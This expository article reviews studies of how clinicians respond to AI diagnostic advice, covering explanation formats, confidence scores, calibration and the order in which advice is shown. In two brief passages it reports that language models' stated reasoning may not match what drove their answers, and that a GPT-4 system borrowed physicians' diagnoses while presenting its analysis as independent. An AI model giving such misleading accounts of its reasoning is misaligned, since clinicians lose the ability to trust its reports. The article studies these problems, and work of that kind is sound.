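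Very few researchers have tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice, although this is a large part of the argument for requiring explanations. Ud Din and colleagues found six imaging studies that explicitly tested this. Two had negative results, one had mixed results and one found no effect. The two with positive results were Cabitza and colleagues' experiments with similar cases and with evidence on both sides, which had 26 participants in total.

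## Written explanations from language models in diagnosis

The neurosurgeons who worked with heatmaps could see which part of a scan had influenced the model, but had to guess what the bright region meant. A language model can write a fluent explanation that names a finding, relates it to medical knowledge about a disease, and says why another disease fits less well. A clinician can then check each statement against the patient.

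A language model's written reasons are more output from the model, whereas a heatmap or feature score is a calculation, however rough, about the model that gave the answer. A language model generates text piece by piece, choosing each piece to fit the text so far, and nothing in this procedure guarantees that a stated reason influenced the answer.

### Reasons that need not match the computation

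In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists advice from the language model GPT-4. One patient was a 59-year-old woman with a painful right eye that had been blind for years. She had a mass in the eye socket and signs of cancer in her liver, lymph nodes and spine. When asked for a diagnosis and a step-by-step explanation, GPT-4 correctly identified a melanoma that had started in the eye, but the explanation printed in the paper is odd in three ways.

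GPT-4's explanation opens with the diagnosis and then lists the reasons. Because the model generates text in order, the listed reasons can't have contributed to the opening sentence. The step about imaging also repeats the case description almost word for word, so a reader can't tell whether GPT-4 used the scan. (Some models score well on benchmarks of questions about images even without the images.) One step is headed "Pathological Confirmation", although the case description gives no laboratory result and mentions only that surgeons removed the eye, partly to obtain tissue.

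Newer reasoning models write out their steps before they answer, so the steps can affect the answer. But researchers have often found that these steps, too, give a plausible rationale that does not reflect what drove the output. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that unfaithful explanations do little to help people verify a model's reasoning.

A language model's written explanation can be useful to a physician, who mainly needs to know what is wrong with the patient. If the stated reasons are true and relevant, they are evidence about the patient regardless of what produced them. But she can't conclude from a good argument that the model reached its answer by the same reasoning, or that its next answer deserves more trust.

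### One case in three formats

Suppose a 58-year-old man has sudden, severe chest pain that spreads to his back. His blood pressure is 175/95 in the right arm and 138/80 in the left. A blood test shows slightly raised troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. He has a tear in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery, but the model misses it. Here is its advice in three formats (the case and the advice are invented):

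| Format | What the physician reads |
|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | Heart attack. |
| Ranked list | 1. Heart attack: fits the severe pain and the raised troponin. 2. Blood clot in the lungs: can cause both, but pain spreading to the back is less typical. 3. Inflammation around the heart: possible, but the pain usually changes with posture. 4. Pneumonia: less likely without fever or cough. 5. Spasm of the gullet: would not raise troponin. |
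| Step-by-step reasoning | The raised troponin indicates damage to the heart muscle. Pain from the heart can spread to the back. Blood pressure is high but equal in both arms, which makes a tear in the aorta unlikely. The most likely diagnosis is a heart attack. |

The mistake matters because blood thinners, a standard treatment for a heart attack, are dangerous for a patient with a torn aorta.

### The experiment with 101 radiologists

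Access to a good language model does not necessarily improve a physician's diagnoses. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with conventional resources in a randomised trial with 50 physicians. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the physicians' reasoning, even though the model performed well by itself. How the advice is written may make a difference, and Spitzer and colleagues tested this directly.

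The experiment included 101 radiologists in the United States, with 13.6 years of medical experience on average. Each was randomly assigned to one of four groups. One group had no AI advice, and the other three each saw GPT-4's advice in a different form: a diagnosis, sometimes with a brief rationale; five ranked diagnoses with a short justification for each; or step-by-step reasoning for one diagnosis. Every radiologist worked through the same 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* image quiz, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The quiz is normally multiple choice, but the radiologists had to type in a diagnosis, and only fully correct answers counted.

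Spitzer and colleagues did not correct the mistakes in GPT-4's explanations. The table gives a range wherever the rate of following advice differed between correct and incorrect explanations.

| | Bare diagnosis | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists (24 more had no AI) | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| GPT-4's accuracy by itself | 75% | 65% (first item), 80% (anywhere in the list) | 80% |
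| Radiologists' accuracy, compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Followed GPT-4 when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2 points). Radiologists shown the reasoning also did better than those shown only the diagnosis, by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2), and those shown the list, by 9.7 points (3.2 to 16.3).

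Spitzer and colleagues report differences in accuracy between the groups, but their other figures allow an estimate of the scores themselves. GPT-4 alone diagnosed 16 cases correctly, or 80%, and was more accurate than every group. Radiologists who saw reasoning were right in at least 91% of those 16 cases, which is about 73% of all cases. Their overall accuracy was therefore between about 73% and 80%, and radiologists without AI scored between about 60% and 68%.

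The radiologists found the three kinds of advice about equally helpful, so asking them would not have shown a hospital which format worked best.

### How much of the gain came from the format

Each format used a different prompt, and the prompts changed GPT-4's answers as well as their presentation. For the woman with the painful eye, GPT-4 concluded melanoma when it reasoned step by step but left it out of the ranked list. The experiment therefore compares formats that also differed in accuracy. GPT-4 was right in one more of the 20 cases with reasoning than with the bare diagnosis, which could account for up to five percentage points of the 7.2-point difference.

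Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this effect in two ways, with different results. When they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were right, the odds of a correct answer with reasoning were still about 1.7 times those with the diagnosis alone and 2.8 times those with the list.

A further analysis included only cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both right in all three formats or both wrong in all three. Accuracy was 78% without AI, 90% with the bare diagnosis, 96% with the list and 94% with reasoning, so reasoning no longer had an advantage over the list. The percentages correspond to eight of the 20 cases. With accuracy this high, GPT-4 must have been right in nearly all of them, so the comparison shows that the formats convey correct advice about equally well, but it can't show which one protects against errors.

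There were few error cases, and they differed between the groups. GPT-4 was wrong in five cases with the bare diagnosis, seven with the list (judged by its first item) and four with reasoning. If the wrong diagnoses in the list group were more convincing, radiologists would have followed them more often in any format. The radiologists also gave no answer before seeing the advice, so some who "followed" a wrong diagnosis may have reached it independently.

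Even at face value, the figures support a narrower conclusion than the one Spitzer and colleagues draw. They write that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct errors, and LMU Munich's *Medical diagnoses* (2026), a press release about the study, repeats the claim. Radiologists who saw reasoning followed wrong advice far less often than those who saw the list, but about as often as those who saw a bare diagnosis. They did better than the bare-diagnosis group because they received correct advice more often and were more likely to follow it.

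### Why a list and an argument might have different effects

Given a ranked list of five diagnoses in the case of the torn aorta, the physician would look for the one that best fits the patient. That is good practice if the right diagnosis is on the list, because it makes her consider alternatives. If it isn't, she would be choosing among wrong diagnoses instead of searching for the right one. Spitzer and colleagues cite 1978 research on branching diagrams of possible causes, which suggests that a longer list creates a stronger illusion of completeness.

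The ranking also gives a physician who can't decide between two items a reason to take the higher one. The notes on the four lower items mostly explain why they fit less well, which strengthens the case for the first. No statement in the invented list is false, so a physician could check every line without discovering that the answer is wrong.

This default may partly explain the list's effect in the experiment. GPT-4's first item was wrong in seven cases, but in three of those the right diagnosis was second, so a radiologist who compared the items could have found it. Spitzer and colleagues also suggest that the list lacked explicit reasoning for each diagnosis. This can't be the whole explanation, because the list they print includes a justification for every item, and the lists were on average slightly longer than the step-by-step explanations (209 words against 189).

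When a model explains its reasoning for a single diagnosis, the physician can check each claim and has no list of alternatives to limit what she considers. The invented argument wrongly claims that blood pressure is equal in both arms. If she notices the error, she has a reason to reject the conclusion, and the difference between the arms also points her to the right diagnosis.

But the argument can also persuade. Without the sentence about blood pressure, the two remaining reasons would still be true and the text would read just as smoothly. To find the mistake, the physician would have to notice that a fact was missing. A reader who isn't sure what to look for may find two correct reasons reassuring and accept the wrong conclusion.

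The radiologists in the experiment may not have checked the steps very strictly. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right but its reasoning contained an error, they followed it 94% of the time, compared with 91% when the reasoning was also right. They may have recognised the correct diagnosis and ignored the faulty step, which would be sensible. But if they had been judging the advice by its steps, they would probably have followed it less often when a step was wrong.

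### Layout and reliability in a conversational system

The same explanation can also be arranged in different ways. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with 22 general practitioners and a mock-up of a conversational diagnostic system. The doctors had to distinguish lung diseases that look alike, such as early cancer, tuberculosis and inflammation. They had up to 90 seconds with each case before seeing the AI's diagnosis. They could then open a window with the explanation before choosing from three answers.

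Chu and colleagues presented the explanation as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or text with key points highlighted. They also had the AI make more errors in half of the cases. Each doctor worked through 40 cases, five for each combination of layout and error rate.

| | Decision tree | Flowchart | Table | Highlighted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.3% | 95.5% | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| Time per case, reliable AI | 79 s | 99 s | 85 s | 87 s |
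| Time per case, unreliable AI | 107 s | 113 s | 91 s | 96 s |
| Mental workload (lower is easier) | 6.87 | 8.35 | 7.34 | 7.92 |
| Stated trust (out of 5) | 4.05 | 3.53 | 3.02 | 4.17 |

The layout had no significant effect on accuracy. The AI's reliability did, but the effect was small. Doctors were 97.5% accurate with the reliable AI and 95.5% accurate with the unreliable one, or roughly 11 and 20 wrong answers out of 440 each. They had already studied the case and had only three options, so most of them probably didn't need the AI. With so few errors, the experiment could hardly have detected a layout that helped doctors catch bad advice.

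Layout and reliability interacted only in their effect on how long the doctors took. Doctors were fastest with the decision tree when the AI was reliable, but they took 28 seconds longer with it when the AI was unreliable, compared with six seconds for the table. Chu and colleagues suggest that the doctors spent the extra time checking. They may have, since a tree shows each branching point where the AI could have gone wrong, but they were not significantly more accurate with the tree, so there is no sign that checking helped.

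Doctors trusted highlighted text most, and eight of the 22 preferred it, often because they knew it from other chatbots. They trusted the table least, although they were about as accurate with it and usually quick.

### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

Researchers can measure the harm from wrong advice more directly by inserting the errors themselves. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that used this method. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians diagnosed patients in six written cases and could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group's suggestions were free of errors, while the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the other group's. The group with the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

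All of these physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the course covered how to evaluate a model's output, so the physicians were probably better prepared than most of their colleagues. Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger than the difference between the groups.

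A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Seventy-two trained physicians assessed six cases, and the advice for three of them contained deliberate errors. Both groups could open the same advice, but one also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light signal for the advice on each case. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

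The rating averaged the scores of three language models from different families, so it gave the physicians a second opinion on the advice rather than a better explanation of it. This may work less well outside a trial. Other models can probably detect an error that a researcher has planted in otherwise good advice, but they may share the mistakes that a model makes by itself, in which case the light would be green even though the advice was wrong.

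In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians first diagnosed patients alone, then saw a language model's answer, and then saw its chain of thought and analysis. When the model's answer was biased, the physicians' own answers frequently stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce this effect. The confidence intervals are very wide (the odds ratio for the last step is 54, with a range from 7 to almost 7,000), which suggests there were very few cases of one kind. "Stayed the same" also includes physicians who were already right and ignored bad advice. Many participants seem to have noticed the problem, because they rated biased answers more negatively.

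None of these trials shows that a wrong answer is more dangerous when it comes with a fluent explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Wrong answers can also mislead clinicians without any explanation. The review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

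### What could change with better models

Spitzer and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from early 2024, which is now several generations old. Its accuracy varied from 65% to 80% depending on the prompt, and this difference is the part of their result least likely to hold for newer models. Newer models often reason before they answer, even if the user sees only a short reply, so a hospital can choose how to display answers without losing the benefit of the reasoning.

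The poor result for lists may not last either. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list may be suitable when the model is accurate, and a list helped residents in a more recent study. According to OC Academy, five thoracic radiologists and five residents read 93 difficult chest cases and wrote down what they saw. Gemini 3.0 Pro then ranked five diagnoses from their descriptions, without seeing the images. The residents' accuracy rose from 56.8% to 65.2%, according to Omnicuris, while the specialists' did not change significantly. No group in the study received step-by-step reasoning, so it doesn't show which format is better.

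Readers would still tend to treat a list of diagnoses as complete if the model were better, but this would matter less often because the list would omit the right diagnosis less often. Readers might also still be able to check the model's argument, but that depends on its mistakes being visible, and a model that writes better would leave fewer visible mistakes.

A study in *Radiology* from August 2026 gives some evidence of this problem. According to *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, Song and colleagues had ten readers assess 100 chest cases with advice from GPT-5 or GPT-4o. GPT-5 was right in 76% of cases working from radiologists' written descriptions, while GPT-4o was right in 27% working from the images. The researchers also rated the quality of each written rationale.

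When the rationale was better, readers were less likely to reject correct advice (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept wrong advice (odds ratio 1.71). At these ratios, a reader who would otherwise reject 30% of correct suggestions and accept 30% of wrong ones would reject 25% and accept 42%. In one case, the model mistook a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura (the membrane around the lungs) for a synovial sarcoma and gave a rationale that scored four out of five. Four of five readers accepted the diagnosis.

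The researchers did not assign good and bad rationales at random. A wrong diagnosis that resembles the right one is easier to defend, and readers might have accepted it without any rationale. So some of the effect may come from the cases rather than the quality of the rationales.

In this study, readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54). In a brain MRI study covered in AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much*, more experienced readers also benefited less from a language model. A department that gave written AI advice mainly to its junior staff would be helping those who benefit most, but they are also the least likely to notice when a well-written explanation is wrong.

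## Confidence scores and the timing of AI advice

A physician who can't judge the argument for a diagnosis may still be able to use a simpler cue, the system's level of confidence. Designers can show this as a label, a probability or a set of probabilities. They also have to choose whether the advice appears before or after the physician gives her own answer. Both choices change how professionals use the advice, even though neither involves an explanation.

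### Four displays for the same skin lesion

Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues (2020) reported an early comparison of displays, and one of the larger ones, in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*. They had 302 people in 41 countries diagnose pictures of pigmented skin lesions, choosing among three malignant and four benign diagnoses. More than half of the participants were dermatologists, and most of the others were dermatology residents or general practitioners. They first answered alone, then saw one of four kinds of support and answered again.

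| What the raters saw | Effect on accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's probability for each of the seven diagnoses | from 63.6% to 77.0% | 4.6 s |
| The AI's probability that the lesion was malignant | no improvement | 5.2 s |
| Similar images with known diagnoses, which the AI selected | no improvement | 16.5 s |
| How often earlier human raters had chosen each diagnosis | improvement | 4.5 s |

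The same neural network produced all three AI displays, so the difference came from what each display showed. A malignancy probability of 84% doesn't help a dermatologist choosing between melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, since both are malignant. Tschandl and colleagues point out that it might be enough if she only had to decide whether to take a biopsy.

Raters took more than three times as long with the similar images as with the probabilities, and they opened fewer of the images as the test went on. This is hard to reconcile with the good results for similar cases in Cabitza and colleagues' small experiment. The results may differ because Tschandl and colleagues' display didn't state a diagnosis, so raters had to work one out from the resemblances. Selecting or arranging the images differently might have worked better.

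Raters who saw the seven probabilities tended to keep their own diagnosis if the AI ranked it second or third, and to switch if the AI gave its top diagnosis a much higher probability than theirs. A single label would not have shown them how close the two diagnoses were.

The probabilities made no noticeable difference for experts who were already confident, but experts who were unsure gained about 13 percentage points. The least experienced raters often deferred to the AI even when they had been confident.

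Tschandl and colleagues also rearranged the probabilities in some cases so that a random wrong diagnosis had the highest one. The median gain of 9.5 points became a loss of 6.3 points, and the change misled experts as well as everyone else. A confidence display that persuades people to accept right answers will also persuade them to accept wrong ones, unless the confidence is lower when the AI is wrong.

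### When 80% should mean 80%

A system is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of 100 lesions it marks as 80% likely to be malignant, about 80 should be malignant. If only 55 are, a dermatologist who removes all 100 will remove 45 harmless lesions instead of the 20 she expected. If 95 are malignant, she may delay removing some she should have removed at once.

Calibration is different from accuracy. If 7% of the findings on a checklist are present in a set of X-rays, a system that gives every finding a probability of 7% is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it never distinguishes one X-ray from another. A system can also be calibrated overall and misleading for particular groups of patients. Suppose it gives 50 young and 50 old patients an 80% probability of having a finding, and 48 of the young and 32 of the old have it. The 80% is correct for the 100 patients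 together, but the rate is 96% among the young and 64% among the old.

An image classifier usually produces its percentages by calculating a score for each possible diagnosis and rescaling the scores to add up to 100%, not by counting how often it was right in the past. The percentages add up to 100% even when the image shows none of those diagnoses. A radiologist interviewed in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know."

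Confidence scores are least dependable on images unlike those in the training data. Tschandl and colleagues tested their network on photographs taken by patients. Some were of poor quality or showed kinds of lesion absent from the training data. The network correctly diagnosed 53.9% of these photographs, compared with 76.2% of the standard test images. A hospital can check calibration by sorting its own past cases into bands by the AI's confidence and calculating how often the AI was right in each band.

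In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested an AI that read X-rays of dogs and placed a red triangle beside each finding with a confidence of 60% or more. Only 52% of the flagged findings were present, whereas at least 60% should have been if the confidence figures were calibrated. The researchers had chosen X-rays that experts disagreed about, so the tool may be better calibrated in ordinary work, and they warned participants not to read the figures as real frequencies. But radiologists aren't told which images are hard in ordinary work, so they may not know when to trust the figures less.

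Professionals also have to combine a probability with what they already know. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and overlooked how much the predictions overlapped with their own information. If a radiologist suspects pneumonia because of a hazy patch, and the AI's probability is high because of the same patch, she shouldn't count the patch twice.

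Strong and colleagues found 53 healthcare studies on explanations or the communication of uncertainty. Thirty-eight reported better understanding and accuracy, but 22, including some of the same studies, found that certain formats made the task harder or led people to infer more certainty than the AI's output justified.

In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (2026), nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI had drawn on MRI scans. When they could also see the AI's uncertainty, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. These figures don't show whether the physicians became better at spotting bad outlines. Greater trust is not a sign that an uncertainty display works, because a good display should lower trust in some outlines. A physician who is alerted to a doubtful region should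 also probably spend longer on it.

### Anchoring and commitment

A professional can see the AI's advice as soon as she opens the case (AI-first), or only after she has recorded her own answer, which she may then revise (own-first). The neurosurgeons with the heatmaps and Tschandl and colleagues' raters all worked own-first. Researchers have to compare the two orders to find out what effect the order itself has.

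The main risk of showing the AI's advice first is anchoring, the tendency to start from the first figure or answer one sees and adjust it too little. A radiologist who sees a fracture flagged on the screen will look for a fracture, and may stop looking once she finds a line that could be one. She may also never form the different opinion she would have reached without the AI.

A professional who decides before seeing the AI's advice has an independent answer to compare with it, which should make a wrong suggestion easier to notice. But she is also committed to her answer, and accepting conflicting advice means reopening a finished case and admitting a mistake. Fogliato and colleagues cite research in which people who reversed a decision felt more regret afterwards, even though reversing it had improved the outcome.

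### Veterinary radiologists rarely changed their answers

Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each examined 40 X-rays and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's confidence figures and flags from the start, and eight saw them after giving provisional answers. The table compares their final answers. "Clear-cut findings" are those on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least.

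| | AI-first | Own-first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| The same, critical findings only | 67% | 65% |
| The same, non-critical findings only | 76% | 65% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images for which they called the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

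The AI-first group followed the AI's advice more, whether it was right or wrong. The difference almost disappeared for critical findings, which need immediate care, perhaps because the radiologists examined them more carefully.

The flag had an influence beyond the confidence score. A finding with a confidence of 60% is hardly more likely to be present than one with 59%, but only the first got a red triangle. The AI-first group reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, compared with 25% and 40% in the own-first group. The own-first group gave nearly all their answers before seeing the flag, so their 15-point rise probably reflects the findings themselves. Subtracting it from the AI-first group's 28-point rise leaves 13 points as a rough estimate of the triangle's effect.

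The own-first group evaluated 10,560 findings and revised only 70 of them, including about 5% of those on which they disagreed with the AI. This was probably too few. At the end, the group still disagreed with the AI on 11% of findings. Their accuracy was 90% and the AI's was 94%, which means that the AI was right in about two-thirds of the remaining disagreements. (The standard was a majority vote of other radiologists, so some of the AI's "right" answers are debatable.)

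Overall accuracy was 91% in the AI-first group and 90% in the own-first group. Accuracy is a poor measure here because 93% of the findings were absent, so someone who answered "no" to everything would have outscored both groups.

When radiologists in the AI-first group saw a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a second opinion from a colleague in 22% of cases, compared with 9% in the own-first group. This suggests that some of them were weighing the AI's output rather than simply copying it, although participants varied widely in how often they asked for help.

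Dermatologists in another experiment were also reluctant to change their answers. According to *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), they switched to the AI's correct answer in only 139 of the 1,384 cases (10%) where their own was wrong, and kept their correct answer in 487 of the 569 cases (86%) where the AI was wrong. Because they changed the other 82 correct answers to wrong ones, the net gain was 57 correct answers, compared with 815 if they had always followed the AI. The experiment had no group that saw the AI's advice first, so we can't tell whether the dermatologists kept their answers because they had already committed to them or because they distrusted the tool.

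AI advice can change how confident people are in an answer even when it doesn't change the answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents read mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. They changed their classification in 9.7% of readings, and their confidence changed in 19.2%, usually upwards. A second look without AI might have had some of the same effect. *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection* (2026) reports that AI support made readers of dental X-rays more confident in both their right and wrong answers. Among students and general dentists, confidence became a weaker sign of being right.

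### Lay judges gave up good answers

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, found people much less inclined to keep their first answer. They modelled their task on RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, with officials confirming or modifying its assessment. In the first experiment, 150 lay people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI's assessment fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

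One group judged each case before seeing the AI's assessment, which they then had to confirm or modify. The second group confirmed or modified the assessment first and then gave their own judgement. In the case where the AI was wrong, 66% of the first group judged correctly before seeing its assessment. Only 37% of the second group did, even though the assessment was no longer on the screen when they gave their own judgement.

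But the own-first group lost most of this advantage when they saw the AI's assessment. Their accuracy fell from 66% to 43%. The AI-first group's accuracy at the same step was 34%, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

Few people adopted the AI's wrong answer outright. Of the 74 people in the own-first group, 32 were right at this step, ten agreed with the AI, and the other 32 must have chosen "medium", the only remaining option. Counting only those who agreed with the AI would miss the people who chose "medium", who moved halfway towards its answer and were also wrong.

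Agudo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 260 people, nine cases and clearer evidence. The AI was wrong in three cases. When the statements in those cases pointed to innocence, the own-first group put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average before seeing the AI's assessment. The AI-first group put it at 28 on average after seeing the assessment. With the assessment on the screen, the groups again did about equally well, with only 31% of the own-first group and 30% of the AI-first group right in all three cases.

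Asking people for a judgement before showing them the AI's advice therefore improved that judgement, but didn't stop them from changing it once they saw the advice. Agudo and colleagues suggest keeping the first judgement on record and having a third person resolve any disagreement between it and the AI.

### Physicians did well in either order

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared two orders, own-first and AI-first, in a randomised trial with 70 US physicians and a customised GPT-4. The physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses with evidence for and against, chose a final diagnosis, and proposed next steps. The 43 physicians in the own-first group did this with conventional resources such as medical databases, then pasted their answers into the system, which was supposed to analyse the case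 independently before comparing its answers with theirs. The 27 in the AI-first group could use the system from the start.

Graders who didn't know the source of an answer gave the AI-first group an average score of 85% and the own-first group 82%. The difference of 3.0 points was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The own-first group had scored 75% before seeing the AI's advice. Part of their improvement could have come from reconsidering the case, since there was no comparison group that did so without AI.

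The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part most relevant to the patient's care. The own-first group still gained from the advice on this part, with scores rising in 52 cases and falling in 12.

The order affected the AI as well as the physicians. Everett and colleagues noticed that the model seemed to borrow from the answers physicians pasted in, although its instructions were to analyse the case on its own first. They checked 58 cases. In the own-first group, the model's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases. Lists the model wrote without seeing any physician's answer matched this closely in only 3%.

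This undermines the purpose of a second opinion. A physician who sees her own diagnoses in the AI's list will feel reassured, but the agreement means little if the model took them from her. The dog X-ray classifier didn't have this problem because its output depended only on the image. It is safer to give a language model only the case at first, save its analysis, and then add the physician's answer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes a similar workflow, in which the model analyses the case and later prompts the clinician to paste in her nearly finished reasoning.

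### Why the results differ

The best order depends partly on how often the AI is right. On the clear-cut findings in the veterinary study, the AI-first group was two points more accurate when the AI was right and four points less accurate when it was wrong. At those rates, AI-first is more accurate overall if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. This estimate is very rough because it rests on 19 people, but it helps to explain the pattern. Agudo and colleagues' AI was right in exactly two-thirds of cases. Fogliato and colleagues' AI was right on 94% of findings, and GPT-4 alone scored at least as well as the physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial, so following the AI more closely was likely to improve accuracy in both studies. The estimate also treats all errors as equally bad, including those where a physician abandons a correct diagnosis.

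System accuracy can't explain why the veterinary radiologists kept their first answers and the lay judges did not. Expertise is one likely reason, since radiologists have more grounds for trusting their reading of an image than lay people have for trusting their reading of seven witness statements. The interface may also have contributed, because the radiologists could keep their answers by doing nothing, while the lay judges had to click "modify" and enter theirs again, so agreeing with the AI was easier. Nobody seems to have tested these two explanations against each other.

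The physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial were also experienced, but they revised their answers readily. Even the 14 in the own-first group who never chatted with the AI beyond the required input all changed something. Their answers were lists, and a physician can add a diagnosis or a test to a list without admitting that anything on it was wrong, whereas changing a yes/no finding means admitting that the first answer was wrong.

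In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians wrote treatment plans, then saw AI recommendations and could revise their plans. Their adherence to clinical guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. Most of the shortcomings in their original plans were omissions. The physicians left 22.1% of plans unchanged in primary care cases but only 7.5% in specialist cases, which suggests that people are less committed to an answer when they know they are outside their field.

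Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 clinical studies found that simultaneous review worked better than a sequential hand-off, according to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*. This doesn't establish that AI advice should come first, because a hand-off is not necessarily the same as a clinician answering first and then revising, and an average over many studies can't show which order is safer when the AI is wrong.

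### Making people answer first

Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing" for steps that interrupt a quick judgement and make people think. An interface can require users to give their own answer before it shows the advice, show the advice only on request, or delay it while the user considers the case.

Much of the evidence for these steps comes from lay people. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) in which participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who answered before seeing the AI's advice did better when the AI was wrong, although they still followed some bad advice. In an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), participants predicted whether defendants would miss their court date or be arrested before trial. They were most accurate when they made a prediction before seeing the algorithm's, but Fogliato and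 colleagues describe the gain as marginal. In their own earlier experiment with lay people, Fogliato and colleagues found no difference between answering before and after seeing the algorithm's prediction.

Results from lay people may not carry over to professionals. The dermatologists who accepted only 10% of correct advice were more attached to their own answers than members of the public had been in a similar experiment on dating works of art. A step that makes lay people suitably cautious could make experienced clinicians ignore advice they should take.

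*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (2026) reports that trainee teachers, who are closer to professionals, benefited from having to work out a teaching plan and a rationale before seeing the AI's recommendation. Writing a rationale should help because trainees can compare it with the advice point by point, but it could also strengthen their commitment to their own plan. The researchers didn't measure either mechanism.

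The trials by Fogliato and colleagues and by Everett and colleagues tested a rule that practising professionals make their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice. In the Everett trial, physicians also had to write down evidence for and against each diagnosis, but both groups did this, so the trial didn't measure the effect of giving reasons. It also didn't include deliberately wrong advice, and the rule should help most when the advice is wrong.

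Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice seems to add only a modest amount of time. The veterinary radiologists averaged a little over three minutes per image in both groups. Everett and colleagues' physicians averaged 631 seconds per case in the AI-first group and 688 in the own-first group, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding six participants who hadn't followed the instructions, the own-first average was 723 seconds, 92 seconds (about 15%) longer than the AI-first average.

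Showing AI advice second may hurt professionals' opinion of it more than it slows their work. On a seven-point scale, the veterinary radiologists rated the AI's help with speed at 4.2 when its advice came first and 2.5 when it came second, though they took about equally long either way. Professionals who feel that advice arrives too late to be useful may stop reading it. This would be a problem for alerts in live clinical systems and for the human-first rule that researchers have proposed for fact-checkers.

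Patients may prefer that clinicians make their own assessment before seeing the AI's. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (2026), people who read descriptions of medical consultations were wary of diagnostic AI, but not when the physician looked at its output only after making her own assessment. Many saw this order as protection against over-reliance. The veterinary radiologists' results support this view to some extent, but the lay judges' results suggest that answering first offers little protection if the next screen makes it easy to abandon that answer.

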